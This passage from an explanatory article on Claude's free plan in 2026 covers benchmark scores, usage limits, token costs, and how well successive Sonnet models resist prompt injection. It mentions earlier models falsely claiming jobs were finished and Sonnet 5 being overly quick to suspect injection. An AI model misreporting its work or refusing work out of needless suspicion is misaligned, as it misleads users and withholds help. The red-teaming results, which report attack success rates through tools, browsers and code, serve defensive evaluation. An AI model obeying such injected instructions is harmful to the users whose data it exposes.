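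The worst results are also the least relevant to the free plan, which did not let Claude operate a computer screen or a browser. The coding test is closer to file creation, and the Agent Red Teaming benchmark is closer to connectors. Gray Swan developed that benchmark with the UK AI Security Institute, and it covers 19 scenarios in which attacks reach the model through its tools. Anthropic reports that Sonnet 4.6 did significantly better on the benchmark than Sonnet 4.5 and about as well as Opus 4.6.

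### Sonnet 5 and Sonnet 5.5

Anthropic tested Sonnet 4.6 again for the Sonnet 5 system card, which it published on 30 June 2026. It used stronger attacks this time, and Sonnet 4.6 did much worse in two of the three settings. The table again gives results without extended thinking, first for the model alone and then with safeguards. All figures are shares of attempts.

| Successful attacks, June 2026 | Sonnet 4.6 | Sonnet 5 |
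|---|---|---|
| Coding | 45.26% / 8.70% | 0.29% / 0.13% |
| Computer use | 14.4% / 6.32% | 6.04% / 3.82% |
| Browser | 47.3% / 0.39% | 1.01% / 0% |

In the browser tests, the attack success rate against Sonnet 4.6 without safeguards rose from 0.29% in February to 47.3% in June, although only the tests had changed. For the June test, professional red-teamers, who attack systems to test them, wrote the attacks for 129 environments, and Anthropic chose environments in which the model was certain to see the attack. In the coding tests, the attacker had trained against a group of models that included Sonnet 4.6, so Anthropic says Sonnet 4.6's coding results are not directly comparable with those of the other models.

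This makes the comparison with Sonnet 5 less fair, but the new results still matter to people who used Sonnet 4.6. Real attackers can also practise against a model once it is public. VentureBeat found a similar figure for Sonnet 4.6 in the browser test (50.7% with extended thinking) in Anthropic's 28 May system card for Opus 4.8. Sonnet 4.6 remained the free default for another month. The February results show how well the model resisted the attacks used in February, but they were a poor guide to its safety later.

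The safeguards greatly reduced the success rate of attacks against Sonnet 4.6, to under 1% in the browser test and 8.70% in coding. Even so, at least one attack succeeded in each of the 40 coding scenarios.

Anthropic also had Gray Swan run a competition with 11 new scenarios, in which experts attacked several companies' models for prizes without knowing which model they were attacking. Of the attacks on Sonnet 5, 0.19% succeeded, compared with 1.41% for Sonnet 4.6, 3.08% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and 6.66% for Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash. Anthropic tested its own models without the extra protections in its products, while the other companies' models ran as their customers use them. That difference did not favour Claude, but Anthropic did commission and publish the comparison. OpenAI's own results are hard to compare with these because its system card for GPT-5.5 covers only known attacks on connectors,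 according to VentureBeat.

For free users with connectors, the most relevant part of the competition is tool use, where attackers' success rate fell from 0.83% against Sonnet 4.6 to 0.35% against Sonnet 5. Most attackers would probably succeed less often than the competitors, who were experts and could try repeatedly against a known task. Resistance also has a downside, as some Anthropic staff who tried Sonnet 5 before its release found it too quick to suspect prompt injection.

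It is less clear how well Sonnet 5.5, the free default since 28 September, resists these attacks. The summary of its safety tests in Anthropic's online Transparency Hub (2026) does not include a prompt-injection result. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Sonnet 5.5* (2026) reports that the model matched or improved on Sonnet 5 on most measures in a broader automated audit of its behaviour.

Results for related models give a rough idea of how well Sonnet 5.5 resists prompt injection. On a newer benchmark that Gray Swan built with British and American government institutes, attackers succeeded within 15 attempts 1.0% of the time against Opus 5.5 and 7.1% against Haiku 5.5. Sonnet 5 did about as well as Opus 4.8 on this benchmark. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* gives a rate of 5.5% for Opus 4.8. Sonnet 5.5 probably falls between Opus 5.5 and Haiku 5.5, as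 it does in size and price.

On the same benchmark, attackers succeeded 83.2% of the time against Haiku 4.5, which free users could choose until October. Anyone who switched to it to make their allowance last longer was using a much more vulnerable model, and could not have known this from its price or speed. Haiku 5.5 largely closed this gap. Attackers succeeded against it most often, 24.4% of the time, when it was operating a computer screen, which free users cannot have it do. In tool use, they succeeded 4.0% of the time.

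The newest large models resist prompt injection even better. The Decoder reports that no attack succeeded against Opus 5 in the 129 browser scenarios, but free users have no access to Opus. OpenAI said in December 2025 that prompt injection may never be fully solved.

### Advice to users and the controls they lack

Anthropic advises people to watch Claude while it creates files and to stop it if it uses or accesses data unexpectedly. Claude describes what it is doing as it works, and users can review what it did in the sandbox and report problems with the thumbs-down button. When Willison first tried the feature in 2025, he quoted a warning on the switch for an earlier version of the setting, which said that network access "has security risks".

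VentureBeat reports that Willison objected to this kind of advice when writing about Cowork, arguing that it was unfair to ask non-programmers to watch for suspicious actions. His objection applies at least as strongly to the free plan, where file creation is on by default and many people will use it without having read a help page. The choir's treasurer would have to notice one odd step among several she doesn't understand, during a task she handed over to save time.

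She can protect herself better by limiting what Claude can reach. She can disconnect the drive when she doesn't need it, or upload one statement instead of connecting the drive. She can also turn off the sandbox's network access in the settings. Claude can still create files, but only with the software already installed there. Turning it off stops programs in the sandbox from sending data out, but Anthropic notes that data can still leave through connectors, which have their own links to outside services.

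Owners of Team and Enterprise accounts can switch file creation off for everyone, limit the sandbox to software packages, or add specific websites it may reach. Since May 2026, Enterprise administrators have also been able to choose which connectors, and which tools within them, each group of staff can use. In August, Anthropic added a scanner to Enterprise plans that checks skills from outside sources for malicious content. Free users can turn features on or off for themselves, but they have no administrator to set limits and no scanner to check skills they download from others.

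The sandbox's network access is off by default for new Enterprise accounts and on for free accounts. Anthropic gives conflicting information about Team accounts, stating in one place that access is off by default and in another that it is on for software packages. Having access on is convenient for people who just want a spreadsheet, since Claude can install what it needs without asking them to change anything. But it means that free users, who are the least likely to have technical help, start with a less cautious setting than large companies with their own security staff.

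## Test results: how close Sonnet 4.6 came to the strongest models

The term "frontier-level" appears in the launch post for Sonnet 4.6 only in quotations from customers. One praised the model's "frontier-level reasoning", another its "frontier-level results" on complex apps and bug fixes. Anthropic itself wrote that the model "approaches Opus-level intelligence" and that Opus 4.6 was still the strongest option for the deepest reasoning. In the system card, Anthropic described Sonnet 4.6 as generally below Opus 4.6 and gave it a lighter safety assessment for that reason.

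The gap between Sonnet 4.6 and the best public model on the same tests matters to free users, and so does how much those tests differ from an ordinary free chat.

### How Epoch AI combines many tests into one score

The best independent comparison comes from Epoch AI, a research organisation that measures progress in AI. Epoch AI says its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) draws on 41 benchmarks. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. Once the best models get nearly everything right, their scores are too close to show which is better. Companies also choose different benchmarks for different models, so two models may have few tests in common.

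Epoch AI borrows its solution from educational testing, where item response theory makes it possible to compare students who sat different exams. The method estimates a capability C for each model, and a difficulty D and a slope s for each benchmark. A model's expected score on a benchmark is then:

1 / (1 + e^(−s(C − D)))

A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%, and the slope sets how fast the score rises with capability. With a slope of 0.1, chosen only for illustration, models with ECIs of 153 and 157 should score 57% and 67% on a benchmark of difficulty 150. On a much easier benchmark, of difficulty 120, they should score 96% and 98%. Hard benchmarks therefore separate strong models more clearly than easy ones do.

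Epoch AI estimates benchmark difficulty and model capability together from test results, rather than having staff decide which benchmarks are hard. It treats a benchmark as difficult if capable models do badly on it, and a model as capable if it does well on difficult benchmarks. It can then compare two models that never took the same test, as long as results from other models link the tests they did take.

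Epoch AI's scale sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, and has no maximum. Epoch finds that the best score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, or one point every 26 days.

A single score doesn't show where a model is strong or weak, and Epoch AI warns that a highly specialised model may score low despite being very good in its field. Scores also shift as new results come in. Sonnet 4.6 had 152.2 points in Epoch's data from 1 September 2026 and 153 on its model page, while Opus 4.8 had 157.7 in the September data and 160 on its page. Gaps of a few points are therefore meaningful only within one version of the index.

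### Fourth among 160 models at release

Epoch AI's *Claude Sonnet 4.6* gives the model 153 points, compared with 156 for Opus 4.6, 157 for OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and 153 for Google's Gemini 3 Pro. The 157 appears to belong to GPT-5.2 Pro, the version that uses the most computing power on an answer. In the September data, the ordinary GPT-5.2 had 153.3 points, about one more than Sonnet 4.6. Epoch ranks Sonnet 4.6 fourth among the 160 models it was tracking at release.

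The comparison omits the model that was probably the best on sale that day, OpenAI's GPT-5.3 Codex, released on 5 February. Its estimated score in the September data was 156.2, four points above Sonnet 4.6. Epoch's 90% ranges barely overlap, at 149.9 to 154.3 for Sonnet 4.6 and 153.7 to 159.7 for GPT-5.3 Codex. Sonnet 4.6 was very likely behind, though possibly not by much.

The upgrade was large. Epoch AI's *Claude Opus 4.5* gives Sonnet 4.5, the previous free default, a score of 148 and Opus 4.5 a score of 152. Opus 4.5 ranked second among 148 models when Anthropic released it to paying customers in November. Twelve weeks later, free users got Sonnet 4.6, which scored slightly higher than Opus 4.5.

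Results on single benchmarks varied much more than the overall scores. On ARC-AGI-2, where a model has to work out the hidden rule behind a few pairs of coloured grids, Sonnet 4.6 scored 60%, behind Opus 4.6 at 69% but ahead of GPT-5.2 at 54% and Gemini 3 Pro at 31%. On SimpleQA Verified, which tests knowledge of short facts, Sonnet 4.6 got 36% right and Opus 4.6 got 47%. Free users can partly make up for this by asking Claude to search the web. Willison noted that Sonnet 4.6's knowledge was reliable up to August 2025, compared with May 2025 for Opus 4.6.

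Sonnet 4.6 did poorly on chess puzzles, solving 23%, but the larger Opus 4.6 solved only 21%, while GPT-5.2 solved 60%. For some kinds of problem, then, paying for Anthropic's larger model did not get users closer to the best available results.

Epoch AI's *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (2026) reports that Claude models do better on programming benchmarks, and worse on mathematical ones, than their general scores would predict. If Sonnet 4.6 fits that pattern, it was closer to the strongest models on coding questions than on hard proofs.

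### Anthropic's own results by type of work

Anthropic tested Sonnet 4.6 on more tasks than Epoch lists, and these results show where it fell short of larger models. The table lists the main ones, from Anthropic's system card. Figures are percentages except for GDPval-AA, which is a rating like those used in chess. The GPT-5.2 column covers all versions of that model.

| Test | What a model has to do | Sonnet 4.5 | Sonnet 4.6 | Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.2 | Gemini 3 Pro |
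|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified (coding) | Fix real problems in existing software | 77.2 | 79.6 | 80.8 | 80.0 | 76.2 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 (coding) | Complete tasks by typing commands | 51.0 | 59.1 | 65.4 | 64.7 | 56.2 |
| OSWorld-Verified (computer use) | Edit documents, browse and manage files with mouse and keyboard | 61.4 | 72.5 | 72.7 | – | – |
| MCP-Atlas (connectors) | Find and use the right tools across several services | 43.8 | 61.3 | 59.5 | 60.6 | 54.1 |
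| GDPval-AA (office work) | Produce documents, slides and spreadsheets for 44 occupations | 1276 | 1633 | 1606 | 1462 | 1201 |
| ARC-AGI-2 (reasoning) | Work out the rule behind a set of grids | 13.6 | 58.3 | 68.8 | 54.2 | 31.1 |
| GPQA Diamond (reasoning) | Answer graduate-level science questions | 83.4 | 89.9 | 91.3 | 93.2 | 91.9 |
| Humanity's Last Exam, no tools (reasoning) | Answer expert questions from many subjects | 17.7 | 33.2 | 40.0 | 36.6 | 37.5 |

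Sonnet 4.6 scored about the same as Opus 4.6 at fixing software and operating a computer. It trailed Opus 4.6 by six points on Terminal-Bench, by seven on Humanity's Last Exam and OpenRCA, and by more than ten on ARC-AGI-2. In OpenRCA, a model searches through records from a company's computer systems to find the cause of a failure. Sonnet 4.6 found the cause in 27.9% of cases, Opus 4.6 in 34.9% and GPT-5.2 in 19.4%.

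Sonnet 4.6 did best at office work, and GDPval-AA is the closest of these tests to what free users can do with file creation. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, gives each model 220 professional tasks, a command line and a web browser. Judges then compare two models' finished work without knowing which model produced which. Sonnet 4.6 scored 27 points higher than Opus 4.6. If the ratings work as they do in chess, judges would choose Sonnet 4.6's work over Opus 4.6's about 54% of the time and over Sonnet 4.5's about 89% of the time. That is close to a tie with Opus 4.6, but a very large improvement for people who had been using Sonnet 4.5 a week before.

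The two models were also close on other tests of office work, though neither was ahead on all of them. On a test of researching companies' financial filings by Vals AI, another testing company, Sonnet 4.6 scored 63.3% and Opus 4.6 scored 60.05%. On Anthropic's internal finance test, which has about 50 tasks, mostly spreadsheets, Opus 4.6 beat Sonnet 4.6, which beat Opus 4.5. Real work usually involves several rounds of correction, but Anthropic notes that its internal test measures only a single attempt.

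Opus did better on longer tasks. In Vending-Bench 2, a model starts with $500 and runs a simulated vending-machine business for a year. Sonnet 4.6 finished with $7,204 and Opus 4.6 with $8,018. An average run cost $265 with Sonnet and $682 with Opus, so Sonnet reached about 90% of Opus's final balance at 39% of the cost.

Companies choose which results to publish, and Anthropic warns that models may have seen some test questions in training. It raises this concern about Sonnet 4.6's score of 95.6% on AIME 2025, a school mathematics competition. The ARC-AGI-2 results are less likely to have this problem because the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, uses private puzzles.

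On benchmarks that both Epoch and Anthropic report, Epoch's figures are somewhat less favourable to Sonnet 4.6. On SWE-bench Verified, Sonnet trails Opus 4.6 by four points in Epoch's data and by just over one in Anthropic's. On Terminal-Bench, Epoch reports 53% for Sonnet and 80% for Opus, a far wider gap than Anthropic found. A difference that large probably comes from the software around the model, which controls how it enters commands and recovers from errors. Anthropic used the same software for every model it tested, so its smaller gap compares the models themselves better.

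### What Claude Code users preferred

Anthropic also reported that developers with early access to Sonnet 4.6 in Claude Code preferred it to Sonnet 4.5 about 70% of the time and to Opus 4.5 59% of the time. The developers found that Sonnet 4.6 read existing code more carefully before changing it, followed instructions better and less often built something more elaborate than the task needed. They also reported fewer false claims that a job was finished.

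Anthropic gives no sample size and does not say whether the developers knew which model they were using. Both omissions matter more for the 59% result than for the 70% result. With 100 independent comparisons, the margin of error on 59% would be about ten percentage points, so the models could be tied. With 1,000, the margin would be about three points and the preference would be clear. The 70% result would be convincing with either sample size, unless developers favoured Sonnet 4.6 because they knew it was new.

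The direction of the result is plausible, because Epoch also rates Sonnet 4.6 slightly above Opus 4.5. But the post has no preference figure for Opus 4.6, which had replaced Opus 4.5 as Anthropic's top model twelve days earlier.

Free users also tend to do different work from these developers. Their accounts don't include Claude Code, and the developers mostly praised the model's performance in long sessions on large codebases. Better instruction following and fewer false claims of success would help anyone, but someone who wants a letter rewritten may care more about tone, which these tests did not cover. The launch did not include a comparable test among free users.

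### How test settings differed from a free chat

A model's score depends partly on how much thinking the tester allows. Developers can set Sonnet 4.6's effort level, which controls how much work it puts into a task, and can let it decide when to think at length. For most of its published results, Anthropic turned thinking on and used the highest effort level, called max. It averaged the results over several attempts, so they reflect typical performance at that setting rather than the best attempt.

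The settings of a free chat in February 2026 were more modest, as far as the evidence goes.

| Setting | Anthropic's tests | Free chat in February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Thinking | On in most tests, at max effort | Extended thinking was a Pro feature, and the launch post gives no effort level for chats |
| Context window | Up to 1 million tokens, depending on the test | 200,000 tokens |
| Tools | Chosen for each test, including a command line and control of a screen | Web search, file creation and connectors |
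| Length of a task | Up to 100 actions per task in the computer-use test | Whatever fits in the five-hour usage limit |

Free users therefore probably got Sonnet 4.6 without extended thinking, which would weaken its answers most on puzzles, mathematics and science. Sonnet 4.6 scored 60% on ARC-AGI-2 when the ARC Prize Foundation allowed it 120,000 tokens of thinking, which could cost up to $1.80 at the API price. A free user who pasted in one of the puzzles would have got much less thinking and probably a worse answer.

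OpenAI's models show how wide such a gap can be. In Epoch's September data, GPT-5.5 has 158.7 points and GPT-5.5 Instant, the version for quick replies, has 143.6. Anyone who read the score for GPT-5.5 and then used Instant would have expected a much more capable model than they got. Instant is a separate model, however, so the 15-point difference cannot be applied to Claude.

Sonnet 4.6 seems to have depended less on thinking in some kinds of work. It beat Sonnet 4.5 by eight points on Terminal-Bench, which Anthropic ran with no thinking budget. Anthropic also turned thinking off for CyberGym, which tests whether a model can reproduce known security flaws in real software. Sonnet 4.6 scored 65.2%, close to Opus 4.6 at 66.6% and far above Sonnet 4.5 at 29.8%, although it had a tool for reasoning between steps. Anthropic told developers that the model performed strongly at any effort level,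 "even with extended thinking off". These tests are technical, but they suggest that free users still got much of the improvement over Sonnet 4.5.

More effort doesn't always help. Sonnet 4.6 did slightly better at high effort than at max on both ARC-AGI-2 and OpenRCA. Willison found an extreme case in September when he gave Sonnet 5.5 his usual test for a new model, drawing a pelican on a bicycle. At max effort, it used 128,000 tokens on thinking, which cost $1.28, and ran out of tokens before it drew anything. One effort level lower, it produced a good picture in 41 seconds for less than six cents.

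Epoch AI tested Sonnet 4.6 with no thinking and with thinking budgets of 16,000 and 32,000 tokens, but its index gives the model one overall score. According to AIgazine, a minor news site, the index uses each model's strongest result across its settings. If so, Sonnet's score of 153 is an upper estimate for a free chat. Epoch tested Opus 4.6 with up to 120,000 tokens of thinking and at max effort, so part of Opus's lead may come from higher settings.

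The smaller context window did less harm. One test of long conversations requires a model to find a particular item among several similar ones, such as the fourth poem on a given subject. With 128,000 to 256,000 tokens of text, Sonnet 4.6 scored 90.6 out of 100, compared with 91.9 for Opus 4.6 and 10.8 for Sonnet 4.5. The gap between the two newer models was wider on texts of roughly 500,000 to a million tokens, where Sonnet 4.6 scored 65.1 and Opus 4.6 scored 78.3. Free users could not enter texts that long, so they rarely encountered this weakness.

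Sonnet 4.6 answered 33.2% of Humanity's Last Exam correctly without tools and 49.0% with them. By 17 February free accounts had web search and could run code, so the higher figure may be the better guide to what free users could expect, though the model did less thinking for them than in the tests. Sonnet 4.6 also had strong results at operating a computer, but the free plan did not include that ability.

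On balance, the claim that Sonnet 4.6 was a frontier-level model was fair for office documents and everyday coding, where it matched or nearly matched the best public models. The claim overstated the model's ability at difficult reasoning, even under test conditions, and more so in chats on the free plan.

### The gap from September 2025 to August 2026

Epoch's data from 1 September 2026 show the gap between the free default and the best public model over time, on a single version of the index. In the table, the lag is the time since any public model first reached the free default's score. Gemini 3 Pro, released on 18 November 2025, was the first to reach Sonnet 4.6's score.

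| Date | Free default | ECI | Best public model | ECI | Gap in points | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 29 September 2025 | Sonnet 4.5, new | 146.9 | GPT-5 | 150.0 | 3.1 | 5.5 |
| 16 February 2026 | Sonnet 4.5 | 146.9 | GPT-5.3 Codex | 156.2 | 9.3 | 10.0 |
| 17 February 2026 | Sonnet 4.6, new | 152.2 | GPT-5.3 Codex | 156.2 | 4.1 | 3.0 |
| 29 June 2026 | Sonnet 4.6 | 152.2 | Fable 5 | 162.5 | 10.3 | 7.3 |
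| 30 June 2026 | Sonnet 5, new | 155.9 | Fable 5 | 162.5 | 6.6 | 4.8 |
| 31 August 2026 | Sonnet 5 | 155.9 | Fable 5 | 162.5 | 6.6 | 6.8 |

The February upgrade more than halved the gap in points between the free default and the strongest models, and cut the lag from ten months to three. By the end of June the best scores had risen, and the free default was again about ten points behind. An open-weight model that anyone can download, GLM-5.2, released by the Chinese company Z.ai on 16 June, scored almost exactly the same as Sonnet 4.6.

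Each new Sonnet started further behind the best score in points, with the gap growing from 3.1 to 4.1 to 6.6. In months, the gap fell from 5.5 to 3.0 and then rose to 4.8, with no clear trend. The measures disagree because the best score rises in jumps. Converting the point gaps to time at a constant 14 points a year instead gives lags of 2.7, 3.5 and 5.7 months.

Even Epoch AI gets a different rate when it compares open-weight models with the best closed ones. It finds an average gap of 8 points since January 2026 and an average lag of four months. At 14 points a year, an 8-point gap would be a lag of nearly seven months.

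The estimates for individual models are uncertain too. Sonnet 4.6 would have been more than six months behind in February if its true score were at the bottom of its range, and only about two months behind if it were at the top. The increase of 2.5 points between the starting gaps in February and June is small compared with the error in the scores. The increase is probably real, because Epoch's range for Sonnet 5 lies entirely below its range for Fable 5, but 2.5 points is a rough estimate.

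Fable 5 is a debatable choice for the best model in June. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, reports that when Artificial Analysis tested Fable 5, safety measures passed roughly 8% of the tasks to Opus 4.8. Scores that include those tasks reflect both models and may understate Fable 5's ability. It is also unclear which of Anthropic's strongest models people could use on 30 June. Willison (2026), in *What's new in Claude Sonnet 5*, discussed how Anthropic had managed to release Sonnet 5 "without being blocked by the US government", which suggests that its stronger models faced such obstacles. With OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro in place of Fable 5, the gap on 30 June would be 5.8 points, still larger than in February.

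### Sonnet 5 and Opus 4.8

When Anthropic launched Sonnet 5 on 30 June, it described the model's performance as close to that of Opus 4.8. Epoch's September data support this, with 155.9 points for Sonnet 5 and 157.7 for Opus 4.8. The gap of 1.9 points was smaller than the 2.8 points between Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 in February, but Opus was no longer Anthropic's largest class of model. Anthropic stated in the system card that Sonnet 5 did not advance its capability frontier beyond its Opus and Mythos models.

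The Decoder (2026) reported that Sonnet 5 slightly beat Opus 4.8 on real-world knowledge work. Sonnet 5 also roughly matched Opus 4.8 on BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure facts on the web, after Anthropic corrected a chart that had understated Sonnet 5's result. Anthropic allowed up to 10 million tokens for the corrected result, fifty times the standard context window, and used compaction to keep the search going longer than any free chat could.

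Results on a second index, from Artificial Analysis, were similar but depended on effort. Sonnet 5 scored 53 at max effort, six points more than Sonnet 4.6 and two to three behind GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8. It used about 40% more output tokens per task than Sonnet 4.6 to reach that score. Anthropic raised usage limits in chat and its other products to allow for higher effort levels and wrote that users could choose the level that suited them. It did not specify in the announcement whether free users had the same choice. If their chats ran at a lower level, the gap between Sonnet 5 and Opus 4.8 was wider for them than the scores suggest.

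Opus 4.8 was soon an outdated comparison, because Anthropic released Opus 5 on 24 July. Opus 5 scored 161.6 in Epoch's September data, nearly six points above Sonnet 5. On 1 September Artificial Analysis (2026) scored Opus 5 at 63 and the new Fable 5.1, at its second-highest effort level, at 65. If Artificial Analysis scored its index the same way in both months, the free default went from two or three points behind Opus to ten points behind in nine weeks.

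### Sonnet 5.5 in the autumn

Sonnet 5.5 replaced Sonnet 5 on 28 September, four weeks after the date of Epoch's data, so the last step in the comparison is an estimate. If the best score had kept rising at 14 points a year, it would have been about 166 by then. Sonnet 5.5 would have needed almost 160 points, nearly four more than Sonnet 5, to start no further behind the best score than Sonnet 5 had. This was achievable, since Sonnet 5 had improved on Sonnet 4.6 by about that much.

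There is some evidence that Sonnet 5.5 was close to Anthropic's larger models in coding. Willison wrote on launch day that it appeared to be almost as good as Opus 5.5 on some coding tasks, including popular demonstrations of 3D animation. The web page he built on the free plan showed a 3D pelican riding a bicycle, and he called it "a solid effort". One prompt is a very small sample, however, and hardly any of the other tests used the free plan. Claude models also do best at coding relative to their general ability.

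The best models may also have improved faster than the trend. Epoch later listed a best score of 173 on its model comparison pages, which don't show whether that model was on public sale. Epoch AI's *Claude Opus 4.8* puts OpenAI's best model from April at 163 on the same version of the index. A free model would have needed at least 166 points to be as close to 173 as Sonnet 5 had been to Fable 5 in June. No public model scored that high in the spring, and Sonnet 5.5 would have needed an unusually large improvement to reach it. Sonnet 5.5 probably narrowed the gap when it came out. But AI Toolbox dates Anthropic's next Fable model, Fable 5.2, to 9 November, only six weeks later, and the free plan did not include it.

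## Usage limits and the cost of free use

Anthropic publishes the rules of the free plan's usage limit, but not the limit's size or the cost of free use. API prices and the accounts Anthropic filed in autumn 2026 for its planned share sale allow rough estimates of the cost.

### How the five-hour limit works

According to Anthropic, the five-hour period starts with a user's first message, and the full allowance returns when it ends. Someone who asks one question at 9:00 a.m. gets a new allowance at 2:00 p.m. If they come back at 1:30 p.m. with a large task, they can use most of the old allowance in half an hour and then start on the new one.

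The allowance measures work done rather than messages sent. Anthropic's *Usage limit best practices* lists what uses it up:

- the length of the message, the attached files and the conversation so far
- the model and the effort level
- tools such as web search
- artifacts, which are documents or small apps that Claude makes beside the chat
- tasks with several steps, such as running code or creating files

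How quickly a user reaches the limit depends mostly on the number of tokens the model processes, including the earlier messages it reads again at every turn and the tool descriptions that connectors add. A higher effort level uses more tokens because the model writes more before it answers. Compaction also uses more of the limit, probably because the model must read the whole conversation again to summarise it.

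Repeated text counts less toward the usage limit if Anthropic can cache it, which means storing the processed text and reusing it. Documents in a project benefit most, but the cache expires after a period of inactivity, so the documents count in full again with the first message after a long break. Cached text is cheaper for Anthropic to process, so the limit seems to follow its computing costs fairly closely.

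Subscribers can see progress bars showing how much of their limit they have used. Anthropic's guide mentions the bars only for paid plans, while free users get a notice when they reach the limit. A free user may therefore be unable to check whether they have enough usage left before asking for a spreadsheet.

### How many messages a free account allows

Anthropic varies the free allowance with demand and reserves the right to add other kinds of limit. Its November 2026 plan table lists the free plan's usage only as "Limited", both per five hours and per week. The weekly entry suggests that free accounts also have a weekly cap of unknown size.

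The only official figure, from January, is that Pro allows at least five times as much usage as the free plan at peak hours. This ratio can't be converted into a number of messages because Pro has no fixed number either. The November table no longer includes the ratio.

Outside estimates range from roughly 10 to 40 short messages every five hours. SlashGear's *What Is The 5-Hour Limit On Claude's Free Plan* gives the higher figure without a source. It also contradicts itself, mentioning a weekly cap in one paragraph and ruling one out in the next. The lower estimates aren't based on an official number either. Under Anthropic's ratio, these estimates would put Pro's minimum between 50 and 200 short messages per session, a range too wide to confirm or rule out any of them.

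### What free use costs at the API price

Sonnet 4.6's API price of $3/$15 gives a better idea of how much different kinds of use are worth. Suppose a user asks twenty questions in one chat, each 300 tokens long, and gets answers of 500 tokens. The model's input for turn n is the new question plus 800 tokens for each earlier turn:

800(n − 1) + 300

The first turn takes 300 input tokens and the twentieth takes 15,500. Over the whole chat, the model reads 158,000 tokens and writes 10,000. The input costs 47 cents and the output 15 cents, for a total of about 62 cents. If the user asks the same questions in twenty separate chats, the model reads only 6,000 tokens and the total falls to about 17 cents.

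Caching makes the long chat much cheaper. In January Anthropic charged developers $3.75 per million tokens to store text in Sonnet 4.5's cache and $0.30 to read it back, a tenth of the normal input price. At those rates, the twenty-turn chat costs about 25 cents. The saving depends on how quickly the user replies, because the standard cache lasts only five minutes.

File creation costs more per request. The choir treasurer's budget, described earlier, takes about seven calls to the model to open the skill, search the drive, read the bank statement, read the old budget, write the program, correct it and reply. The input grows from 100 tokens in the first call to 22,600 in the last, because each call includes everything before it. In total, the model reads about 80,800 tokens and writes about 4,200, not counting its short requests to the tools. That costs 31 cents, as much as 36 separate short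 questions.

| Use of Sonnet 4.6 | Input tokens | Output tokens | Cost at API price |
|---|---|---|---|
| One short question in a new chat | 300 | 500 | $0.008 |
| Twenty questions in separate chats | 6,000 | 10,000 | $0.17 |
| Twenty questions in one chat, with caching | 158,000 | 10,000 | $0.25 |
| One budget spreadsheet, without caching | 80,800 | 4,200 | $0.31 |
| Twenty questions in one chat, without caching | 158,000 | 10,000 | $0.62 |

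Running the program for five minutes would cost less than half a cent, since Anthropic charged developers five cents an hour for a sandbox after a daily free allowance. Most of the cost comes from reading the conversation. If the treasurer adds the other eleven bank statements, the conversation grows to about 155,000 tokens, and each later change to the spreadsheet costs at least 47 cents without caching, or about five cents with it.

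These figures leave out the system prompt (the instructions that the app sends to the model with every request) and the accompanying lists of tools. If the prompt and lists take 15,000 tokens, as in the choir example, they add 4.5 cents to each call without caching, more than five times the cost of a short question and its answer. Anthropic sends much the same instructions for millions of people, so it can probably cache most of them, which would cut the extra cost to about half a cent.

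The calculation also shows why message count is a poor measure of the allowance. At API prices, forty short questions would cost 34 cents in separate chats and $2.21 in a single uncached chat. SlashGear advises starting a new chat after about 20 messages and carrying over a summary. It also suggests editing a misunderstood message rather than sending a follow-up, which would leave the failed exchange in the history.

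### How Sonnet's price compared with Opus

Sonnet 4.6 cost 60% as much as Opus 4.6, which was sold alongside it at $5/$25. Some press reports at the launch said Sonnet 4.6 cost a fifth as much as Opus, but that ratio fits Opus 4.1 and had been out of date since the price cut of November 2025. PitchBook's *Anthropic is winning on value not price* (2026) lists Opus 4.8 at the same price as Opus 4.6.

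| Model | API price, input/output | Twenty questions in one chat, without caching | Sonnet 4.6's price as a share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.1 | $15/$75 | $3.12 | 20% |
| Opus 4.6 | $5/$25 | $1.04 | 60% |
| Sonnet 4.6 | $3/$15 | $0.62 | 100% |

At the correct ratio, Opus 4.6 would have cost two-thirds more per token than Sonnet 4.6. This makes the upgrade look less like a bargain and weakens the idea that Opus was simply too expensive to give away, because Anthropic could have made up the difference by allowing fewer messages. Keeping Opus for subscribers also gave people a reason to pay.

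The cost of a finished task depends on the model's success rate as well as its price per token. PitchBook divides the cost of an attempt by the chance that it succeeds, so an Opus 4.8 task that costs 60 cents per attempt and succeeds three times in four costs 80 cents per success. If both models use the same number of tokens, Sonnet 4.6 is cheaper per finished task as long as it succeeds more than 60% as often as Opus 4.6. PitchBook adds that a failed attempt also wastes the time of whoever checks it, which favours the stronger model.

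Later Sonnets were cheaper, though by less than the drop in their per-token prices. Sonnet 5 and Sonnet 5.5 are both priced at $2/$10, so the twenty-turn chat would cost 42 cents if the token counts stayed the same. But AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview* quotes Anthropic's warning that models from Claude 4.7 onwards split the same text into about 30% more tokens. That raises the cost to about 54 cents, which is 13% less than with Sonnet 4.6 rather than a third less.

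Thinking can eliminate the rest of the saving. Developers pay for thinking tokens as output, and Anthropic says thinking is always on in Sonnet 5.5. With 500 tokens of thinking per answer, the chat would cost 64 cents, slightly more than Sonnet 4.6 cost without thinking. Free users may get better answers, but Anthropic doesn't necessarily spend less on them.

The claim that Sonnet cost a fifth as much as another Anthropic model became true again in the autumn, this time for Sonnet 5.5 and Fable 5.1. Sacra's *Anthropic*, a profile by a firm that researches private companies, lists Fable 5.1 at $10/$50 and Opus 5.5 at $4/$20. Sonnet 5.5 also cost half as much as Opus 5.5.

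### What Anthropic's accounts show about the cost

Anthropic's own costs are probably lower than its list prices. The best evidence on those costs comes from Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which companies file with the US Securities and Exchange Commission before selling shares to the public. Anthropic filed it on 26 October and added third-quarter results in an amendment on 2 November.

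These accounts do not allow a direct calculation of what free users cost. Strauss and O'Reilly point out in *Anthropic Needs to Disclose Its Tokenomics Before Its IPO* (2026) that Anthropic does not report how many tokens its models process for customers, what a token costs it, or how much of its contracted computing capacity is in use. Sacra's summary of the filing has one total for computing and infrastructure, which includes work other than answering customers' requests. It does not list the cost of free users separately or include how many of them go on to pay.

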